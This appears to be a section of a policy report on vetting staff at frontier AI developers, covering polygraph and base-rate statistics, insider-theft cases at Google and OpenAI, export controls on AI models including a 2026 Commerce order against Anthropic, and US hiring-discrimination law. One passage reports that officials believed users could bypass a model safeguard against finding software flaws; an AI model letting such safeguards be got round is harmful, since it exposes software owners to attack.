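The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, carried out that evaluation after the Energy Department began testing staff at its nuclear laboratories. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), it found 57 studies good enough to use. Nearly all concerned a specific incident, usually a mock crime that volunteers had or had not committed in a laboratory. The council measured accuracy with an index on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory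 studies and 0.89 in a few studies of real investigations.

Screening is harder than these tests because the examiner has no known incident to ask about and must use broad questions, such as whether the person has ever mishandled secrets. The council still assumed an accuracy of 0.90 and calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 people, 10 of whom were spies.

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
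|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| To limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, an agency would have to investigate about 200 people for every spy it caught. With the second, it could investigate everyone who failed, but it would clear eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that no setting was acceptable for the Energy Department.

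William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar (2019), two longstanding critics of the polygraph, reviewed the research published since 2003 and found no reason to revise the council's conclusions. The American Polygraph Association, whose members give the tests, reported in 2011 that the best-supported methods were right about 87 percent of the time, excluding inconclusive results. Even if that rate held for screening and was the same for liars and truthful people, about 1,300 of the 9,990 innocent people in the council's example would fail.

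Agencies also value the polygraph because it leads some people to confess during the interview and deters others from applying. The council accepted that it can have these effects when people believe the machine works. That is a reason to hold the interview, but it does not support treating a pass as proof of loyalty.

### The arithmetic of rare insiders

The problem in the council's example affects every check, including questionnaires, credit reports and software that flags unusual behaviour. When very few people in a group are insider threats, a check that wrongly flags even a small share of the innocent will flag far more innocent people than real threats.

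Suppose four of a company's 4,000 staff will misuse their access, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A test that flags 70 percent of such people and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would, on average, flag about three of the four (0.70 × 4 = 2.8) and about 200 innocent people (0.05 × 3,996 = 199.8). Only about 1 in 72 of the people flagged would be someone who will misuse their access.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in a form that is easier to reuse. It multiplies the odds before the test by how much likelier the result is for an insider than for an innocent person:

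odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result for an insider ÷ chance of this result for an innocent person)

Before the test, the odds that a given employee is an insider are 1 to 999. An insider is 14 times as likely as another employee to be flagged (0.70 ÷ 0.05), so a flag raises the odds to 14 to 999. An insider is about a third as likely to pass (0.30 ÷ 0.95), so a pass lowers the odds to about 1 to 3,200. The company already had good reason to trust the employee, and a pass adds only a little to that trust.

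The base rate makes an enormous difference, as the same test on the same 4,000 people shows.

| Insiders among 4,000 staff | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider | Chance that a person who passes is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (1 in 10,000) | 0.3 | 200 | 1 in 715 | 1 in 31,700 |
| 4 (1 in 1,000) | 2.8 | 200 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 40 (1 in 100) | 28 | 198 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 315 |

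No company knows which row of the table matches its own base rate. Lyons told senators that federal prosecutors bring ten to twenty economic-espionage cases a year, though he believes there are thousands of incidents. Companies often keep quiet about thefts because they fear alarming investors or losing access to the Chinese market. If he is even roughly right, prosecution counts are useless for estimating a base rate.

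If the company tests only the 80 people with the most sensitive access, the test will wrongly flag about four of them. At 20 hours per case, investigating those four would take one investigator two weeks, compared with roughly two years for the 200 false flags from testing the whole company. The investigator can talk to each of the four and will probably find an innocent explanation.

Testing fewer people does not by itself make a flag more reliable. If insiders are as rare among the 80 as everywhere else, a flagged person still has only a 1 in 72 chance of being one, and the group most likely contains no insider. But a foreign intelligence service would rather recruit someone who can access the model weights than someone in marketing, so insiders are probably more common in this group. If one of the 80 is an insider, a flagged person has about a 1 in 7 chance of being that insider.

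The base rate is higher still after a leak. If only ten people could have taken a document and one of them must have, a person flagged by the same test has about a 61 percent chance of being the culprit. This is one reason a test defensible in an investigation can be a bad way to screen a workforce.

A company could also give the 200 or so flagged people a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about two insiders and ten innocent people would fail both. But real checks are seldom independent. An engineer with a sick parent in Tehran may fail reviews of foreign contacts, travel and money sent abroad, all because of that parent.

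Catching 70 percent of insiders is also optimistic for existing tests. Suppose insiders are the worst one in a thousand employees on a general scale of misconduct, and scores on both that scale and an integrity test follow a bell curve. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between integrity test scores and misconduct in company records. With that correlation, a test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of staff would catch about one insider in eight. The company would still have to investigate 200 innocent people and would usually find none of its four insiders.

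### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large models, so his job gave him legitimate access to the kind of secrets he took. According to the original indictment, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year, taking more than 500 in all. He pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

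Even a review of his foreign ties in mid-May 2022, three years after he joined, might have been too early to reveal a problem. The emails offering him a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, at about $14,800 a month, were sent in June, after the first uploads.

A review at the end of 2023 would have had much more evidence to consider. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until the following March, and met investors there on the start-up's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own Chinese company. He did not tell Google about either business. Lyons testified that an employer has no way to know that a new hire draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Ding's outside work was easier to discover than such a salary, because he presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing in November 2023.

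Google had several of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged file transfers, restricted access for staff travelling in China and compared where people logged in with where they scanned their badges. But a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office while he was in China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). In early December 2023 Google noticed a new upload and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google discovered the earlier uploads only around 29 December, after he had resigned and it had learned of the Beijing conference.

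Moore and colleagues propose reviewing a departing employee's last 60 days. This review would have covered the December upload but missed the 500 files, the last of which he had taken nearly eight months before he resigned.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The trial evidence included his application in late 2023 to a government talent programme in Shanghai, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of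 economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one year less a day. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Under the current ruling, the best-known theft of AI secrets by an employee was committed by a self-motivated insider, so it does not count as a case of a foreign state's agent. A check designed to find links to Chinese intelligence might have cleared Ding.

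### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The single charge, under the federal Wiretap Act, carries up to five years in prison. As of late November 2026, he faced no charges of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and he had not yet stood trial.

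According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on 30 September 2026 behind a television in an executive conference room that Alfozan had no authority to use. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the rest of the FBI's account. Several weeks before the discovery, Alfozan had allegedly asked an internal AI tool where important meetings took place. Office cameras placed him near the room on ten days in September, and on 5 October a newly installed camera filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI could not recover or decrypt the files on the device's memory card, so it is unclear whether the device recorded anything.

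The prosecutors' claim most relevant to vetting is that the engineer exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to return for a job on an AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which cites WIRED. If the claim is true, some of the contact may have come before OpenAI hired him, and a question about ties to foreign officials could have covered it.

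But the company could not have read the messages, and it is not improper to be offered a job in one's home country. Engineers at leading AI companies often receive such offers. Under the 2022 arms-export rules, employers were to presume a risk for eight countries. Saudi Arabia is not one of them, so a company that copied that list might not have looked further. A company that used Guideline B, which covers ties to any foreign government, would have had reason to.

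The defence argues that the contacts show nothing sinister. In its motion for Alfozan's release, it said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly assumed the investigation was over. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The case can't count as a failure of vetting until it is decided.

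If the charge is true, it also shows a weakness in sorting staff by their account permissions. The device targeted executives' conversations, and an engineer with limited permissions could get close to those conversations by working in the building.

### The Google phone-chip engineers

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted two sisters who had worked at Google, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, who worked at another technology company. They are accused of stealing secrets about phone processors, including their security and cryptography, that had no direct connection with AI models. All three are Iranian nationals and face 14 felony counts between them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). None of the charges has been proved.

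The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that Samaneh moved hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected this, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She signed a statement that she had shared nothing outside the company. Prosecutors call it false, as they do the statement Ding signed four months later. She and her husband then allegedly spent months photographing computer screens, which leaves no record of a file transfer. She allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work screen the night before they flew to Iran in December 2023.

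A background check before any of this might have found only that the applicants were Iranian engineers, two of them married to each other. Google later revoked Samaneh's access over file transfers, and both sisters went on to work for a third company. An employer considering someone in Samaneh's position would very much want to know about the revocation, but it would probably not find out unless Google chose to tell it.

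Khosravi had applied to Google several times, but the company never hired him, for reasons Bloomberg Law does not give. If the indictment is right, Google's secrets still ended up on his work computer, because his wife worked at Google. Rejecting an applicant protects a company only from what that person could have done as an employee.

### Government spies with clearances

Even US intelligence agencies, which have powers that no AI company has, have cleared people who betrayed them. Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, after more than two decades at the CIA, when a divorce had left him short of money. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 assessment records that he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A search for unpaid debts would have shown only that his finances had improved. A colleague reported his unexplained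 wealth that year, but the CIA was slow to follow up, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, but the investigation at hiring missed this. She also passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague became suspicious of her in 1996, five years before her arrest. She spied out of conviction and took almost no money, so there was little for a financial check to detect.

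Both agencies did receive a warning from someone who worked with the spy. But only the cases that ended in an arrest are visible, and nobody has counted how many loyal officers their colleagues also reported. The false-positive rate of colleagues' suspicions is therefore unknown, so there is no basis in these cases for concluding that colleagues are better than tests at spotting insiders.

### Why success is hard to measure

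An AI company would have trouble telling from its own records whether its vetting works. Rejected applicants go to work elsewhere, so the company never learns what they would have done with access. Presumably some are dangerous and most are not. The records also leave out people who saw the questionnaire and decided not to apply, a group that includes both would-be spies and honest researchers who disliked the questions.

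Staff who passed vetting are a poor sample for studying what predicts misuse, because the company has already screened out the people who looked worst. If it refuses everyone with heavy debts, it cannot find out whether debt predicts misuse. The data also count undetected insiders as trustworthy staff. A company that relied on a study of these data would learn to look for people who resemble the insiders it has already caught.

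Even several years without an incident are weak evidence that vetting works. Suppose four would-be insiders apply to a company that has a one-in-four chance of eventually discovering each one it employs. Without vetting, the company has a 32 percent chance of discovering none of them. With the test described above, which keeps out 70 percent, that chance rises to 73 percent. A clean record is therefore only a little more than twice as likely with vetting as without it. A company that is bad at catching insiders will also have a cleaner record than one that is good at it.

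The best way to test vetting would be to admit some flagged applicants at random and see how many misused their access. No company would do this with people who can copy model weights, and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the experiment would need tens of thousands of them to produce a useful result. Employers could run it for less sensitive jobs and measure more common outcomes, such as breaches of security rules. But that wouldn't show whether people who ignore rules about passwords are also more likely to sell secrets.

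Some parts of vetting are easier to test. A company can hire testers to apply under false identities and count how many get through. It can have two reviewers assess the same files independently and count how often they disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong each time. It can also record what it suspected when it flagged someone, and later check how many of those suspicions had an innocent explanation. This would let it estimate its false positives, the type of error that affects the most people.

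Insiders whom vetting misses are too rare for one company to study alone, so useful figures would have to come from several. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report their vetting processes, security violations and insider-risk statistics to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing details of the safeguards could guide a malicious employee. A regulator that received these figures from every frontier developer could at least compare how often each one flags people and how often the flags prove justified. It would need common definitions first, since one company might count a forgotten travel form as an insider incident and another might not.

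## US law on nationality: export controls and discrimination

Under US export law, an employee's citizenship can determine whether a company needs a government licence before sharing controlled technology with them. A wilful violation is a crime. US discrimination law, however, forbids most hiring decisions based on citizenship or national origin, so a frontier developer usually cannot hire only Americans, even though that would be the simplest way to avoid export violations.

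### Which country a person counts as

Two sets of rules govern deemed exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology, including technology that also has military uses. The State Department runs the ITAR, the arms rules that contain the substantive-contacts test. Under the EAR, a deemed export can involve technology or source code, but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read.

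A licence depends partly on the employee's country, which the two sets of rules determine differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) uses the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The arms rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, counts every country where the person has ever been a citizen, plus any where they hold permanent residency.

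Suppose Anna, an engineer working in California on a visa, was born a Russian citizen but later became British and gave up her Russian citizenship. The civilian rules treat her as British. The arms rules treat her as both British and Russian, so she may need a licence to see military data that a colleague born in Leeds could access more easily. If she had become a permanent resident of Singapore after becoming British, the civilian rules would assign her to Singapore, even though she still had a British passport.

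When a person's status is unclear, a company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to decide. According to the bureau's *Deemed exports*, officials then look at family, professional, financial and employment ties. This resembles the substantive-contacts test, but it only determines which country the person belongs to. A Chinese citizen on a work visa cannot use a house and a family in California to show that she should count as American, though a green card would exempt her.

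### When an employee needs a licence

Many foreign employees at an AI company can do their jobs without a licence, because the rules restrict only certain technologies for certain countries and uses. The Commerce Department's control list has no category written for model weights. The Biden administration tried to create one in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

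A model's answers are harder to classify than its weights. Just Security argues that an answer can be controlled technology if it contains certain technical information. A test of whether a model can help design a chemical weapon might therefore release controlled information to whoever runs the test. The company cannot always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the civilian rules, the arms rules or neither.

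If the company needs a licence, it applies for one employee at a time and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone else. They can approve the application with conditions. Until they decide, the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work. Exceptions in the civilian rules let nationals of partner countries receive some controlled technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the arms rules, the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

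Companies manage these restrictions with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements, which an AI company might apply as follows.

| Element | Possible use at an AI company |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | A named executive approves the plan and pays for it |
| Physical security | Only authorised staff can enter rooms where controlled tests take place |
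| Information security | Account permissions match each person's licence status |
| Personnel screening | Staff check restricted-party lists and, for sensitive roles, foreign ties |
| Training | Employees learn what they may not show or explain to a colleague |
| Self-evaluation | Auditors regularly compare permissions with licences |

The plan keeps people without a licence away from the technology and gives the company records showing that it did so, but it does not replace a licence. Just Security recommends that AI companies log what staff type into internal models and what the models produce, because a record of opened files would miss information that a model generated on request. Such a log helps a company find and report a violation, but only after the employee has seen the answer. Just Security therefore suggests excluding some foreign staff from tests designed to draw out weapons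 information, while letting them use the model for other work.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company had given to fewer customers, but with more safeguards. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central demand that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting either model to any destination or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

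Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Officials believed that users could bypass a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding flaws in software. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

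The letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans, but the company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Its own foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that such an order could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

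On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that he had dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Just Security, and Anthropic began restoring access. S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal. The decision applied only to these two models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if a company did not cooperate with the government's voluntary process for new releases.

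Neither the order nor the exemption depended on vetting. A Canadian researcher with years at Anthropic and no suspicious ties lost access on the same terms as someone in Moscow with no connection to the company, and regained it because Lutnick exempted all of Anthropic's foreign employees as a group. A developer therefore cannot count on careful vetting to protect its foreign staff from a similar order.

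### Doubts about the order's legality

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving its technology. A user sends requests and receives answers, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" stretches the word's meaning, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

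In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that lawmakers also thought BIS lacked that power.

The government could argue that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules do not treat the release of object code inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This comparison to object code is strong for ordinary software but less convincing for AI if distillation turns out to be much easier than reconstructing a program.

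Rozenshtein describes another route the government could take. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the letter applied to the models as a whole and did not specify which answers were dangerous. To justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

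One of the legal powers Lutnick used allows BIS to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. BIS had sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Using one to cover every foreign person in the world, including ordinary users in allied countries such as Britain, was unprecedented.

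The other power lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they understood the law to require. Kessler later confirmed there had been no such review and said an "is informed" letter did not need one.

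On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

These doubts mostly concern people who use a model through an interface, whether customers or employees, and are much weaker for staff who handle the weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. An order limited to weights would therefore be easier to defend in court. It would not affect customers and would apply almost entirely to a developer's foreign employees.

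### Whom discrimination law protects

The main federal law on citizenship in hiring is 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, which is part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It bars employers with more than three staff from refusing to hire or dismissing a "protected individual" because of citizenship status. The term covers US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Export law lets almost exactly the same people receive controlled technology without a licence, so an employer has no export-control reason to turn them away.

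A permanent resident loses protection under section 1324b by failing to apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years of permanent residence. Export law has no such deadline. Someone who has held a green card for ten years without applying for citizenship can still work on controlled technology, but generally cannot bring a claim under section 1324b if an employer insists on a citizen. People on work visas cannot bring that claim either.

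Section 1324b allows an employer to restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A defence contract that requires security clearances could qualify, but an official's private suggestion that a company keep Chinese staff away from its models would not. An employer may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified, but this is of little use in hiring researchers, whose skills are rarely identical.

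Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on national origin, meaning where a person or their ancestors came from. It applies to employers with at least 15 staff and covers hiring, pay, assignments and promotion. It protects everyone, including people on visas. But in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that national origin does not include citizenship. Farah had refused to hire a Mexican citizen at a Texas plant where more than 96 percent of the workers were of Mexican ancestry. The Court concluded that Farah was excluding non-citizens rather than people of Mexican origin, but warned that an employer cannot use a citizenship rule to disguise national-origin discrimination.

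That warning could easily apply to an AI company. If it turned away Chinese citizens on visas but hired Indian and French citizens on the same visas, its rule would single out Chinese citizens rather than noncitizens in general. The company might argue that it was following export law, which does treat China differently. That argument would be believable for a job that involves controlled technology, but much less so for a marketing job.

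Title VII has a narrow exception for national security. An employer may turn someone away if the person has not met a requirement, such as a security clearance, that a government security programme sets for the job under a statute or executive order. A company's own vetting policy does not qualify, because the requirement has to come from the government.

Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, covers some of the citizenship discrimination that *Espinoza* left outside Title VII. It gives all persons the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens", including employment contracts. Federal courts in California have long let non-citizens sue under it when employers reject them for not being citizens. Section 1981 doesn't cap damages, whereas Title VII limits some kinds to $300,000 per person even for the largest employers.

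Citizens can also sue under section 1981, at least in the western states. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalised American, sued Meta, alleging that it had passed him over for holders of H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled workers, because it could pay them less. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that the section does not protect citizens. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California, revived it by two votes to one. Justia's *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) summarises the majority's reasoning that if some non-citizens have a greater right to a contract than white citizens, then not all persons have the same right. The dissenting judge thought that the text was ambiguous and that its history weighed against Rajaram. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had earlier reached the opposite result from the majority.

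The ruling did not establish that Meta had discriminated. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the district court refused a second request to dismiss the case in February 2025, and four more plaintiffs had joined by that spring. Citizens and non-citizens can now each sue a company in California for preferring the other group.

A developer that chose, without a government order, to hire only citizens to handle its weights would violate section 1324b every time it refused a refugee or a recent permanent resident on that basis. Transferring existing non-citizen staff off the team might avoid section 1324b, which covers hiring and dismissal. But a visa-holder could still sue under section 1981, which also covers the terms of a job, and staff of Chinese origin could argue under Title VII that the company had aimed the citizens-only rule at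 them.

### General Motors and SpaceX

Employers have more to fear from export violations than from discrimination claims. A wilful violation of the civilian export rules can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. For a first order, section 1324b sets a penalty of $250 to $2,000 for each person affected, and the government raises these amounts for inflation. A judge can also order the employer to hire the person and pay lost wages going back up to two years before the charge was filed. A cautious compliance officer comparing these penalties may collect too much information or exclude too many people.

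In the Justice Department's view, General Motors collected too much information from new employees. The company checked their citizenship because some of its jobs involved controlled technology. Until at least September 2021, it required permanent residents to show a valid foreign passport before they could start, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*. The company had no need for the passport or the person's country of origin, because a green card had already shown that export law did not treat the person as foreign. Between July 2019 and May 2021, it also combined this check with the one for permission to work and asked non-citizens for documents that the law did not require.

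General Motors paid $365,000 in April 2023 and denied breaking the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* required the company to separate its export-control checks from its checks that workers were authorized to work in the US, with a different employee to answer questions about each. The company also had to store the documents for each check separately, even when a worker had used the same document for both.

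In August 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. The department also alleged that SpaceX had wrongly told applicants that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX denied wrongdoing. That November it persuaded a federal court in Texas to halt the case by arguing that the system of administrative judges who would hear it was probably unconstitutional.

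No judge ruled on the hiring claims. In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the department asked to drop the case with prejudice, which would bar it from bringing the same claims again, as Axios reported in *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025). The case was over by early March. The definition of a foreign person has not changed, so export law still gives companies no reason to refuse refugees.

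### Enforcement since 2025

The Justice Department now uses section 1324b mainly on behalf of Americans. In 2025 it relaunched the Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative, a campaign against employers that prefer people on work visas. The initiative's thirteenth settlement, in August 2026, was with OpenAI. To get green cards for some of its staff on visas, the company had to advertise their jobs and show that no qualified American was available. According to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, required applications by post and advertised on late-night radio.

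OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million over fewer than ten jobs, or more than $320,000 per job. That is nearly as much as General Motors paid in total, so a case can cost much more than the statute's low penalties suggest. In October the grocery-delivery company Instacart agreed to pay $5 million over similar allegations, according to *Delivery Company Pays $5M to Settle Immigration Case* (Budd, 2026).

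The campaign has limits. The same month, the department let stand a ruling that advertising a job specifically to H-1B holders is not automatically unlawful, according to INDIA New England News' *US Justice Department Lets Ruling Stand on H-1B-Only Job Advertisements* (2026).

The law still protects refugees and permanent residents, so an AI company cannot safely turn them away. They can sometimes pursue a claim even if the Justice Department does not act. Someone who alleges deliberate discrimination can file a charge within 180 days and, if the department does not bring a case, take the complaint to an administrative judge. Title VII and section 1981 also allow private lawsuits.

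### Keeping the export question apart

The US Justice Department published its advice for exporters alongside the General Motors settlement and revised it a year later. *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) states that neither set of export rules contains any hiring requirement. The rules restrict only what a company may share with an employee. Job advertisements should therefore not present citizenship as an export requirement, and an employer that discusses the subject with candidates should make clear that "US persons" include more than citizens.

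The department also recommends that employers ask about export status only when the job involves controlled technology. The law firm Reed Smith (2023) lists the steps in the reverse order, starting with whether the potential employee is a foreign person. Starting with the job is safer because, if it involves no controlled technology, the company never has to ask, and a rejected applicant cannot claim that the company used the answer.

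Form I-9, which employers sign in the right-to-work check, does not always show whether an employee is a foreign person under export-control rules, though employers are often tempted to use it for that purpose. Employees state on the form whether they are citizens, nationals, permanent residents or other non-citizens with permission to work. The last category combines visa-holders, whose access may require an export licence, with refugees and people with asylum, whose access does not. An export officer who relied on the form would wrongly treat refugees and people with asylum as foreign persons, which is close to the mistake that prosecutors accused SpaceX of making.

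Employers also need to request documents for the two checks separately. Many employees choose to prove their right to work with a driving licence and a Social Security card, which may not show citizenship, while the export check may require proof of status. An employer that asks for both at once ends up telling some employees which documents to bring, and it is illegal to demand particular right-to-work documents because of someone's citizenship. The department advises employers not to write export notes on the right-to-work form.

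A company could divide the questions as follows.

| Stage | Who asks | What they ask | What the answer can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Recruiter | May you legally work in the United States, and will you need us to sponsor a visa? | Whether the company can employ the person |
| After an offer, if the job involves controlled technology | Export staff | Are you a US citizen or national, permanent resident, refugee or person with asylum? If not, what are your citizenships and permanent residencies? | Whether the person needs a licence |
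| First days of work | Personnel department | Documents of the employee's choice | Whether the company has confirmed permission to work |
| Before sensitive access | Security team | The same questions about foreign ties for everyone in the role | Whether to grant, limit or refuse access |

The law does not specify when an employer should ask the export question. Waiting until after the offer is a precaution that keeps the answer from the people choosing among candidates. For the same reason, export staff should tell the hiring manager only what the manager needs to know, such as that a new employee cannot join a certain project before September.

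The June 2026 order complicates this advice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that companies work out which of their users are foreign nationals, in case the government restricts another model. But the Justice Department wants employers to ask only staff whose jobs involve controlled technology, and the model is not controlled until an order arrives. A developer can satisfy both by preparing a short question in advance and asking it only on the day of an order. It would then suspend everyone's access to the model, ask them all the same question and restore access to each US person who answers. This is practical for a few thousand employees, but not for millions of customers.

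### Three applicants

Lin, the engineer from the earlier example, is a Chinese citizen with a green card who has applied to work with model weights. The recruiter asks whether she may work in the United States and learns that she needs no visa. After the offer, the export officer asks whether she fits any category of US person. She shows her green card, which completes the export check. The officer does not ask for her Chinese passport or place of birth, because neither could change the result. The order of 12 June would not have affected her.

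The company may not reject Lin because she is Chinese. Title VII protects her from discrimination based on national origin, and section 1981 from discrimination based on citizenship. Section 1324b may not protect her, because she has lived in America for 11 years and may have missed the deadline to apply for citizenship. She could have a good reason for waiting, since China does not recognise dual nationality and she might need a visa to visit her parents if she became a US citizen. The security team may still review her foreign ties if it asks everyone on the weights team the same questions. It may refuse her access over a serious conflict of interest, such as a hidden salary from a Chinese institute, but it should be able to show that it would have refused a US-born colleague for the same reason.

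Hao, a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, wants a job testing whether AI models can help people make weapons. He tells the recruiter that he will need sponsorship. An employer may generally refuse to sponsor any visas, but if it sponsors other foreigners and refuses only Chinese applicants, it risks a discrimination claim under Title VII. After the offer, the export officer must determine whether the job needs an export licence before the company files the visa petition, because the petition form requires the employer to state whether it does. If a licence is needed, the company must also promise to keep Hao from the technology until it has one.

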